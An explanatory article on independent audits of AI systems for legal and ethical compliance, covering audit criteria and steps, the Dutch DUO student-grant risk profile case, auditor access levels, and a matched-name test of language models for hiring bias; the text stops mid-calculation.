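# Independent Audits of AI Systems for Legal and Ethical Compliance

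## What is an independent audit of an AI system?

In an independent audit of an AI system, auditors use stated criteria to assess the system, its data and the decisions people make with it. The auditors neither built nor use the system, and they have no stake in the result. Auditors have examined software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces, selects advertisements and predicts who will reoffend. Some work for accountancy firms or public authorities, others for universities, newspapers or charities.

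The word "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. Bogen (2025) found in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties organisation, that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. Mökander (2023) points out in *Auditing of AI*, a literature review, that without a shared meaning nobody can easily verify a company's claim that an auditor has looked at its system.

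### From data to score to decision

In this invented example, a software company sells a tool that sorts applications for nursing posts, and a hospital uses it. The company is the developer because it built the tool, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the tool to make decisions. The auditee is whichever of them an auditor examines.

The tool first turns each application into numbers. An algorithm, which is a set of rules for turning inputs into outputs, then combines them:

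score = 10 × (years of experience) + 30 (if the applicant holds a licence) − 15 × (years away from paid work)

A nurse with four years' experience, a licence and one year away from work scores 40 + 30 − 15 = 55. In machine learning, a computer finds the weights, here 10, 30 and 15, by searching for the values that best reproduce past cases, such as the hospital's records of whom it hired. The software company doesn't have to choose them. If earlier managers tended to pass over people with gaps in their careers, the search produces a penalty for gaps. Modern systems can have billions of weights and formulas that are much harder to read, but they also turn inputs into outputs.

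The hospital then sets a cut-off score for interviews. The nurse would be rejected if the cut-off were 60 but interviewed if it were 50. The hospital also chooses whether a recruiter looks at the rejected applications. In this example, the algorithm is the formula with its weights, the data are the old hiring records and the facts in each new application, and the decision process is everything the hospital does with the score.

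Any of these can go wrong while the others work as intended. Mökander recounts the case of a woman with a competitive CV who could not get a job because a data-gathering program had added to her file the alleged crime of someone with the same name and postcode. In another case, Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed about the right cut-off for Amazon's face recognition product. The ACLU ran the product on members of the US Congress and got 28 false matches to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting of 80%. A police force that doesn't read the manual would also use the default, which supports Vecchione and colleagues' view that audits may be most meaningful when they test a system as people actually use it.

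Many audits look for discrimination, which the law defines in terms of protected characteristics such as sex, race or disability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a characteristic. The hospital's tool would do this if its formula took off points for being a woman. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. The penalty for years away from work does not depend on sex directly, but if more of the women applying had taken time out to raise children, women would lose more interviews because of it, and the hospital would have to justify it. The gap in the CV would then be a proxy for sex, meaning a variable that stands in for it. EU law calls the two forms direct and indirect discrimination.

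An auditor may not find the second form by reading the formula. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues made a similar point in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), writing that auditors of internet platforms should not expect to find a line of code that explicitly calls for illegal discrimination, and that the harm may arise only when a particular algorithm is run on a particular set of data.

### The four parts of an audit

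Accountants defined this kind of check long before anyone audited software. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. For an AI system, these reduce to four parts: a subject, criteria, evidence and a conclusion addressed to someone.

An audit needs a definite subject, such as "version 3 of the hiring tool, as the hospital used it from January to June with a cut-off of 60". "The hiring tool" is too vague, because the developer may update it every month. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) applied this requirement in *AI auditing* when they collected 341 academic audit studies, leaving out abstract work on fairness that had no identified target. The subject can also be an organisation. An auditor may examine how the developer trains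 its staff and tests its products, without examining the tool's scores.

Audit criteria are the rules, standards or thresholds against which the auditor judges the evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines them as verifiable or observable conditions, all of which the system must satisfy, stated so that the auditor can form an unambiguous opinion on each. One criterion for the hospital might come from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. It divides each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the employer selects, by the highest group's rate. The result is called the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of disparate impact.

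The evidence is the hospital's log, which shows that 200 of the 400 men who applied got interviews (50%), as did 140 of the 400 women (35%). The impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. The auditor must also confirm that the log is complete, and if the hospital kept no log, the audit cannot continue. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines "auditability" as the capacity of a system to undergo independent assessment, which includes having accessible records and traceable data.

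The tool, in that version and period, therefore fails the criterion. This conclusion does not establish that the hospital broke the law, because the hospital might justify the penalty. It also does not cover disability or other employers.

To qualify under the accountants' framework, an engagement must also produce a report with at least one intended user besides the party responsible for the subject matter, as ICAEW's *The five elements* explains. For the hospital's tool, that user could be the applicants, a regulator or other hospitals thinking of buying it. A finding that only the developer will see is closer to private advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, recommends that a report set out its scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and assurance level, meaning how confident the auditor claims to be given the evidence examined. An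 auditor who saw only a summary of the hospital's log should claim less confidence than one who rebuilt the log from the original applications.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, the software company checks its own tool. In a second-party audit, the hospital, as the customer, checks the tool or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the purpose checks the tool, usually against standards fixed in advance. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing a system of outside audits, gives these as the conventional definitions.

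Not everyone follows the conventional definitions. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a different team within the software company counts as a second party. The more serious disagreement is over a consultancy that the software company selects and pays, which can count as a third party under the conventional definitions. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as a second party and reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor, while third parties are regulators, journalists and non-profits that the auditee has not hired. Birhane and colleagues go furthest and call any auditor under contract to the auditee "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act provides for.

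Lam and colleagues at the audit firm BABL AI accept a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They have a commercial interest in that view, though financial auditing has long worked on the same basis. Readers of a report labeled "third-party" still need to know who chose the auditor and who paid.

### Evaluation, impact assessment, certification, inspection

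An evaluation measures something about a system and doesn't have to end in a verdict. For example, a developer's engineers might find that their hiring tool agrees with experienced recruiters in 82% of cases. That result is neither a pass nor a fail unless someone set a passing figure beforehand. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests calling it an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an "audit" when a product team checks its own work.

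An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects on people, usually written by the developer or deployer. Before switching the tool on, the hospital might note that the tool could disadvantage nurses returning from parental leave or misread foreign licences. According to Lam and colleagues, an assessment produces an open-ended list of risks in order of priority, whereas an audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail. The term's usage also varies. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reserved "impact assessment" for the forecast and called the same exercise in retrospect an "impact evaluation", Computer Weekly reported. Other writers, in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, treat both as kinds of impact assessment.

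After an audit, an authorised body can certify that the tool meets a standard. A hospital can then rely on the certificate without reviewing the evidence. In a related procedure, called conformity assessment, a developer shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. In the EU, some products need a notified body for this, which is an organisation that a member state has designated to do such assessments.

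A regulator's inspection differs from a consultancy's audit because the regulator has legal power. An equality authority might be able to demand the hospital's log and impose a fine, while a consultancy can only ask for the log. The methods may be identical, which is why some authors, including Lam and colleagues, count government inspections as a kind of external audit.

### Technical, legal and ethical criteria

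Mökander sorts audits by the baseline they use. A technical audit of the hiring tool might test it against a specification, such as predicting job performance with a stated accuracy. A legal audit would use discrimination or data protection law. An ethical audit would use voluntary principles that go beyond the law, such as a public promise by the hospital to give every rejected applicant a reason. These types overlap in practice, because an auditor needs measurements to show a breach of discrimination law.

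Two auditors can reach opposite verdicts in an ethical audit from the same evidence. Suppose the hospital asks both whether the tool is "fair". One takes this to mean that men and women should get interviews at the same rate, finds rates of 50% and 35%, and fails the tool. The other takes it to mean that applicants with the same experience, licence and career gap should get the same score, and passes the tool because its formula guarantees this. Neither has made a mistake. Until somebody writes down which meaning counts and how large a gap is tolerable, the verdict depends on the auditor's own values, and a reader cannot check it.

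The written standard in an audit can be a law or a company's own principles. Mökander reports that in 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to assess its use of AI against the ethics principles it had published. The weakness of this approach is that a company can write itself an easy standard. An audit establishes only whether the audited organization met the standard, so the quality of the standard has to be judged separately.

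Fixed criteria can also miss harms that nobody foresaw. Sandvig and colleagues describe how people in 2012 drew viewers from popular topical videos on YouTube by posting unrelated videos with suggestive thumbnails and marking them as "responses". No law forbade this, and Sandvig and colleagues concede that nobody had studied the effects, but they thought a recommendation system that responded to an interest in politics with such videos deserved scrutiny. For this reason Bogen warns against pursuing specific tests at the expense of broad exploration. People often learn which standards they need through such exploration, which supplies criteria for later audits but cannot itself produce a pass or a fail.

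### Where the practice came from

The modern use of the word "audit" draws on two traditions, accountancy and civil rights research. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts. In the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. By the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large studies in which matched testers of different races enquired about the same homes. Researchers later used the same method with written job applications. In the best-known study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper advertisements with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

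Much of the disagreement over how to define an AI audit comes from differences between the traditions it draws on. An accountant works with the auditee's cooperation and provides reassurance, while a housing tester works undercover and looks for wrongdoing. Lam and colleagues, who model their audits on accountancy, require formal access to the system. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), describes an AI audit as a way of learning how a system behaves without access to its internals.

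The usual first example of an audited algorithm is SABRE, an airline booking system developed by American Airlines and IBM. It went into service in 1960 and later let travel agents book flights on most airlines. Employees at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, even when it was not the best one, and began choosing sorting rules that favoured American's flights. They called this "screen science". Agents and competitors saw that the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Rival airlines compiled data on the pattern, and in 1983 the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator, opened an investigation. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the practice and told Congress that displaying American's flights preferentially was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having built the system.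 In 1984 the Board required booking systems to disclose, on request, the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each.

Metaxa calls the rivals' work one of the earliest known AI audits. It was not independent, because the airlines that gathered the data were losing sales to American. They also had no rule on display order to measure SABRE against until the Board wrote one.

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms the way researchers had audited landlords. Housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. Sandvig and colleagues saw that a study of a search engine would instead focus on one powerful company, which would probably fight back. They compared five designs and preferred recruiting or paying many ordinary users to run set queries and hand over the results. They thought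 programs posing as users would carry more legal risk, though Asplund, Eslami and colleagues later used such programs to run the housing test online in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*.

For some years, audits of this kind happened only when someone chose to investigate, as when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, in 2016. Then legislators began to require them. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, made a bias audit a condition of using automated hiring tools. By September 2026, proposals ranged from audits of particular uses to a single body that would test AI systems, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. A California bill, as it stood in July 2026, would create a commission to write standards for AI auditors. It would also let the state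 designate some auditors as independent verification organizations, outside assessors qualified to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 813* (2026) noted that state law did not yet require independent AI audits, although several earlier bills had proposed such a requirement.

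## What does an auditor examine, and in what order?

Laws that call for audits seldom say how to carry one out, and Lam and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on procedure. The work still has a fairly natural order. An auditor agrees on the scope and criteria, maps the system and the people it affects, gathers documents and conducts interviews, runs tests, weighs the findings, reports them, and later checks the fixes. The tests cover the data, the algorithm and the decision process around it.

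### The steps of an audit

In the earlier example of an invented hospital that scores applications for nursing posts, the auditor and the hospital agree in writing, before any testing, on what will be audited, the criteria, the records the auditor may see and who will receive the report. The main danger at this stage is too narrow a scope. If the agreement covers only the formula, the auditor never looks at the cut-off score or at what recruiters do with rejected applications, and the hospital can still tell the public that its hiring tool passed an audit.

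The auditor then maps the system from application form to rejection letter and names each stage. Lam and colleagues suggest doing this through a questionnaire or interviews with staff. A map copied from the developer's manual can be wrong, because people don't always use software as intended. For example, recruiters might read only the fifty highest-scoring applications each week, which would create a cut-off that the manual doesn't mention. The map should also include the applicants, who can describe what happened to them and whether anyone told them why.

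The auditor next examines an evidence file of data, code, manuals, decision logs and interview notes. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the auditee runs them and the auditor judges whether it did so properly. Indirect verification can save effort when a large company has its own audit team, but direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. With either method, the auditee controls most of the evidence. When a document is missing, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the company never wrote it, lost it or withheld it.

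Tests should produce figures that another auditor could reproduce from the same records. Common weaknesses include small samples and searching through many groups for a disparity. An auditor who makes twenty comparisons at the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance can expect one false alarm even if no real differences exist.

For each criterion, the auditor decides whether the system meets it, fails it, or can't be judged on the available evidence. Averaging the results can hide a serious failure in the treatment of one group behind good marks for documentation. The auditor then reports the verdicts and the evidence for them. Rejected applicants learn nothing from an unpublished audit, and Lam and colleagues observe that most auditors publish neither their results nor their methods, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.

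The auditor checks the repairs by rerunning the failed tests on the changed system and recording how the results differ. This step is easy to skip because a company that already has its report has little reason to pay for a second visit, and a developer that has replaced the tool can argue that the old findings no longer apply.

### Data

An auditor first asks where the data came from and why they were collected. The hospital's old records, for instance, show whom managers hired, not who would have been a good nurse. The auditor also checks whether the hospital may lawfully use the records for this purpose. To check coverage, the auditor compares the people in the data with the people the system will judge. If nurses who trained abroad make up 20% of applicants but 2% of the old records, the tool has had little data about them to learn from. The auditor also looks for blank entries, because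 the system has to handle them somehow.

The label is the outcome that a machine-learning system learns to predict. Developers often want to predict something hard to measure, such as ability, but train the system to predict something they already have data on instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with great health needs and offer them extra care. The developer had trained it to predict what each patient would cost.

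Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.

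An auditor who tested only accuracy would have missed this, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the fault because they had a separate measure of health to compare with the score. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, and their measure of bias fell by 84%.

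An auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict a protected characteristic from the tool's inputs. If the auditor can identify most of the mothers among the hospital's applicants from career gaps and postcodes, deleting "sex" from the file does little to prevent the tool from treating them differently.

### The algorithm

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, can mislead. If 4 people in 100 cheat, a program that never accuses anyone is right 96% of the time. Auditors therefore count wrongful accusations and missed cheats separately within each group, although people disagree about which of these errors should be equally common across groups.

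Counting errors also requires knowing whether the system was right about the people it rejected, but the hospital only learns how well the nurses it hired perform. To get around this, the hospital could interview a random sample of applicants regardless of their score.

To test robustness, the auditor resubmits applications with changes that should not matter, such as replacing "registered nurse" with "RN", and measures how much the score changes. To test version control, the auditor can ask the developer to rescore a hundred old applications. If the new scores differ from those in the log, somebody has changed the tool or its inputs, and tests of the current version may not apply to the decisions under audit.

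### The decision process

The auditor asks who set the cut-off and why, then recalculates the outcomes at slightly higher and lower cut-offs to see who gains and who loses.

Organisations often say that a person makes the final decision. The hospital's log would show how often recruiters depart from the tool's recommendation, but a low figure could mean either that they approve whatever appears on the screen or that they looked properly and agreed. To help distinguish the two, the auditor could take 40 old applications from strong candidates, replace their scores with low ones and mix them into a practice batch. If recruiters reject 36 of the 40, the score is in effect determining the decision. Alternatively, the auditor could show the scores to only half the recruiters and compare the two groups' choices on identical files. The auditor can also time the reviews, since someone with thirty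 seconds and no access to the CV can do little except agree.

Frequent overrides can introduce a bias that the algorithm did not have, so the auditor compares how reviewers treat people from different groups who have similar scores.

The auditor also checks whether applicants know that a tool scored them, whether they get a reason they could dispute, and how many appeals succeed. A low number of appeals may only mean that applicants did not know there was anything to appeal.

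### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. In 2024 a vocational student received about €297 a month instead of €91, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). Some students claimed the larger grant while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the whole formula:

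risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + a correction for conflicting age records)

The education factor ranged from 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training to 0.8 for university. A 19-year-old living 6 km from her parents got 65 points before weighting. The weighting raised her score to 78 (high risk) if she was on the lowest vocational courses and lowered it to 52 (medium risk) if she was at university. A DUO employee then went down the list and picked students for a home visit. Amnesty International found that the designers had relied on experience and common sense.

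In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. The education minister stopped the use of the profile and commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

For *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing Prejudice"), Algorithm Audit measured the scores and the staff's selections, and judged DUO's design and documentation of the profile against the 2023 guidelines. It did not rule on whether DUO had discriminated, which it called a legal question. It could not yet measure the effect on students with a migration background because the national statistics office had not supplied the data.

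The auditors could test whether the profile's criteria had any basis because DUO had twice checked students at random. It found improper use in 3.6% of 387 cases in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 cases in 2017. When the profile and staff selected the students, the rate was 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, so Algorithm Audit called the process effective. But in the random samples, age was not reliably linked to improper use, education was linked to it only in 2014, and only some of the distance bands were. The hit rates also depend on DUO's own decisions, which required it to show only that fraud was probable. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reported that students who went to court won one case in four.

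Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows students through each stage, using figures that Statistics Netherlands supplied in May 2024 on the origins of more than 300,000 students. The figures were group totals that identified no individual. Students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, made up 22% of grant holders in 2014, 36% of those with a high-risk rating and 63% of those whom staff selected for a check. They were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, and staff selected them for a check 6.2 times as often.

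Education and distance from parents acted as proxies for a non-European background. In the lowest vocational courses, 63% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university, and students with that background more often lived near their parents. They were also older on average, and because the profile gave younger students more points, age partly offset the effect.

Human selection made the disparity much larger. Among students rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select one with a non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Double counting may be part of the reason. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but they were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a home visit. Algorithm Audit thought this was probably because staff had work instructions to look for students living near their parents,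 which the score already reflected. Staff also excluded student houses from visits. The auditors found no sign of prejudice in individual employees, though they did not investigate how the disparity arose. PwC found that staff carried out more checks in areas with many immigrants, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

An auditor who looked only at the algorithm's overall ratio for 2019 would have missed two disparities. That year, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, so the profile looked fair. The ratio was low because DUO had no address for many of their parents, and the profile put such students in an "unknown" category with a score of zero. Children of non-European migrants were still over-represented in the high-risk categories, and staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as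 often as students of Dutch origin.

The random samples contained only about 25 cases of improper use in total, too few to establish whether students with a migration background actually broke the rules more often. These students' share of the violations that DUO recorded was even higher than their share of the checks. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a memo to the minister, lists three possible explanations: a higher rate of misuse, bias during the home visits, or a magnifying effect from over-selection earlier in the process. The auditors could show, however, that these students were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong.

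The sources disagree about how much warning DUO had. Algorithm Audit found no sign that lawyers or journalists had pointed out the risk of bias in the criteria, but it worked from material that DUO supplied and could not tell whether that material was complete. Amnesty International describes concerns from lawyers and DUO's own employees. According to Erasmus Magazine, PwC found that people knew as early as 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In 2019 DUO checked the profile for direct discrimination and found none, but it appears not to have checked for indirect discrimination.

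Holstege and colleagues, several of them from Algorithm Audit, later asked whether an auditor without data on students' origins could have spotted the problem. Their program grouped the 2014 students by education, age and distance to find groups with unusually many high-risk ratings. To avoid false alarms, they formed the groups on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. In one group of about 35,000, with many vocational students living near their parents, half had a high-risk rating, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two groups. An estimated 41% of that group had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. An auditor could have used the high-risk ratings to decide where to look. But the program used the same three criteria as the profile, so it was likely to find students the profile scored highly. The researchers also still needed the statistics office to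 learn the students' backgrounds.

The government apologised in March 2024, after DUO had switched to random checks. In October a court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the student. In November the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions it had based on the profile since 2012. The government set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*.

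The ministry also planned to bring back risk-based selection in a redesigned form. Amnesty International objected that nobody had yet fully tested the old profile against discrimination law, including its effect on students from poorer backgrounds. A state commission has advised the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether and check either everyone or people chosen at random (Erasmus Magazine, *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*).

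### A prototype for earlier audits

The DUO audits took place after the profile had been in use for eleven years, when some of the documents no longer existed. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders examine a system repeatedly, starting while it is still an idea. They call this "assurance" because they associate "audit" with punishment after the fact.

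The prototype by Kim and colleagues has four parts. A chart sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. An interview guide lists questions for each of these people. A scoring grid, the "maturity matrix", describes four levels of practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and the assessor gives separate marks for how the team worked and what resulted. The assessor then uses a report template to convert the marks into one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The grid's categories are designed to suit any system and to carry equal weight, which makes systems easier to compare but could understate a single grave failing.

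They tried the prototype on a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already withdrawn, and a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency. The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would not. The firm had built its tool under pressure to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. A designer there spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user of the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had on people but could not find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work done long before.

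Six practitioners also gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the framework was sound, although one found it too high-level and others expected assessors to reach inconsistent judgments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all this evidence is early. In the two trials, they collected no data, model results or documentation and interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They therefore tested the interviews but not the examination of outcomes, the step that revealed the disparities at DUO. PwC, which could profit from a market in AI assurance, sponsors a research centre that helped fund the work.

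The prototype also depends on organisations agreeing to take part. One of the six practitioners, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues accept that organisations do not yet have the incentives to do so.

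## How much access does an auditor need?

The auditors of the Dutch student grant checks had the formula, the scores, the staff's selections and, eventually, figures on the students' origins. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers can often only submit inputs to a system and read its outputs. Both kinds of auditor can produce sound findings, but their evidence supports different claims.

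### What each level of access can support

Public information includes advertisements, manuals, privacy notices and research papers. An auditor who read the hypothetical hospital's website could show that the hospital never tells applicants about its scoring tool, or that its account of the tool contradicts the developer's manual. The auditor could not conclude that the tool treats women fairly, because a company's description of a product is not a measurement of how it performs.

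With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the system. The auditor would need only two nursing applications, identical except for a year away from work, to show that the gap lowers the score by 15 points. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields evidence about the specific system and lets the auditor try cases that have not yet come up. The auditor still wouldn't know how many real applicants have such gaps, or where the hospital sets its cut-off.

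Outcome data are records of what happened to real people. From a complete log, the auditor can establish that the hospital interviewed 50% of the men and 35% of the women. But the auditor can't tell from the log alone why the rates differ, or reliably predict how the tool would treat applicants unlike those who have already applied. Comparing groups may also require sensitive personal data, which privacy law restricts.

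White-box access lets the auditor see the model's weights and intermediate calculations. In the nursing formula, the auditor could read off the penalty for career gaps. Interpreting a model with billions of weights requires specialised tools, and even a perfect understanding of it would not show what recruiters do with the scores. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the auditor might see the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word.

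Documents and staff are the best evidence of what the developer knew and chose. An email might show that engineers had noticed the penalty and kept it. But a manual can be out of date and an engineer can misremember, so the auditor needs tests to establish what the system does.

A single organisation seldom holds everything an auditor might need. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a business that deploys someone else's model typically has the logs and the prompts, which are the instructions given to the model, but not its weights or training data. If a hospital uses such a model, an auditor it hires can't get the weights or training data without the developer's agreement.

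### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a system, mainly because queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule out others. Even a form with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible combinations of answers, and a system that accepts free text has vastly more possible inputs, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

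Black-box access also prevents an auditor from examining a system's parts separately, so the auditor can't tell whether a model has stopped producing abusive text or a separate filter is catching it. Nor can the auditor rely on a language model's explanations of its decisions, because they tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently. For an image classifier, the auditor can calculate how much each pixel affects the result and alter the ones that matter most, instead of trying changes at random. Auditors can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples), which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, code and the developer's own test results.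 If an auditor learns that the training examples came from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor knows which biases to look for.

In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor who blogs as mathbabe rejected all five of the paper's criticisms of black-box audits. The auditor uses all available historical data, rather than invented inputs, to see how a system treated actual people. The auditor argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever repairs the system should find the cause. In the auditor's view, doing both jobs would create a conflict of interest, because an auditor would then have a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones.

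The two sides disagree partly because they define black-box evidence differently. For mathbabe, it includes records of past decisions, while Casper and colleagues mean the auditor's own queries and would class deployment details as "outside-the-box" information. The access an auditor needs also depends on the claim being audited. A complete log is better evidence than the model's weights for checking whether the hospital interviewed women at 70% of the men's rate from January to June. But past conversations can't settle whether a general-purpose model would ever help someone build a weapon, because the dangerous request may not have come yet. White-box methods make the search more thorough, but they can't currently settle it either, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for interpreting models are imperfect.

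mathbabe's argument is weaker when it comes to fixing the problems an audit finds. Obermeyer and colleagues could propose a remedy for the US health algorithm because they knew what the developer had trained it to predict. An audit that only identifies a disparity leaves the auditee to find the cause, and the auditee may not try very hard.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies worry that an auditor with deeper access could leak their trade secrets or a model that others could misuse. Some have lobbied to limit what auditors see. As Casper and colleagues report, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of verifying a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

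A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the auditor run analyses through a remote interface. The auditor might develop tests on a mock version with mock data, then send them to the developer to run on the real model. Some combinations of results could still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for ruling on requests that a developer disputes.

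Developers can also give auditors a secure room on their premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. On-site access costs more than remote access but gives auditors more freedom. Confidentiality terms can cover what auditors learn, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be the greater risk, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. But they are unsure whether a developer could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly as its own staff without outside legal backing.

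These measures deal with leaks, but companies also refuse access because the auditor might find something embarrassing. A broadly worded confidentiality clause could even help a company keep such a finding quiet. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to the most capable models as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Some developers have since let evaluators work inside the company.

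### The matched-application test

Outsiders can learn a good deal about an AI system without anyone's permission. In a matched-application test, which uses the method of the earlier résumé experiments, the tester submits pairs of applications that differ only in the name or another signal of identity. A single difference in the response could be chance, but a consistent difference across many pairs must come from the signal, because everything else is the same.

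Gao, Jiang and Yan ran this test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

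The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. In most pairs both candidates got the same answer, so the evidence lies in the 1,396 pairs that split. The White-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 of them and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. If names made no difference, each figure should be near 698. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired data, measures how far the split departs from an even one:

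(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes to the later stages of training caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and their comparison includes only one older model.

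### How many cases?

An auditor who compares two separate groups, such as the men and women in the hospital's log, can estimate the number needed in each group from the two selection rates, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 40% and 30%:

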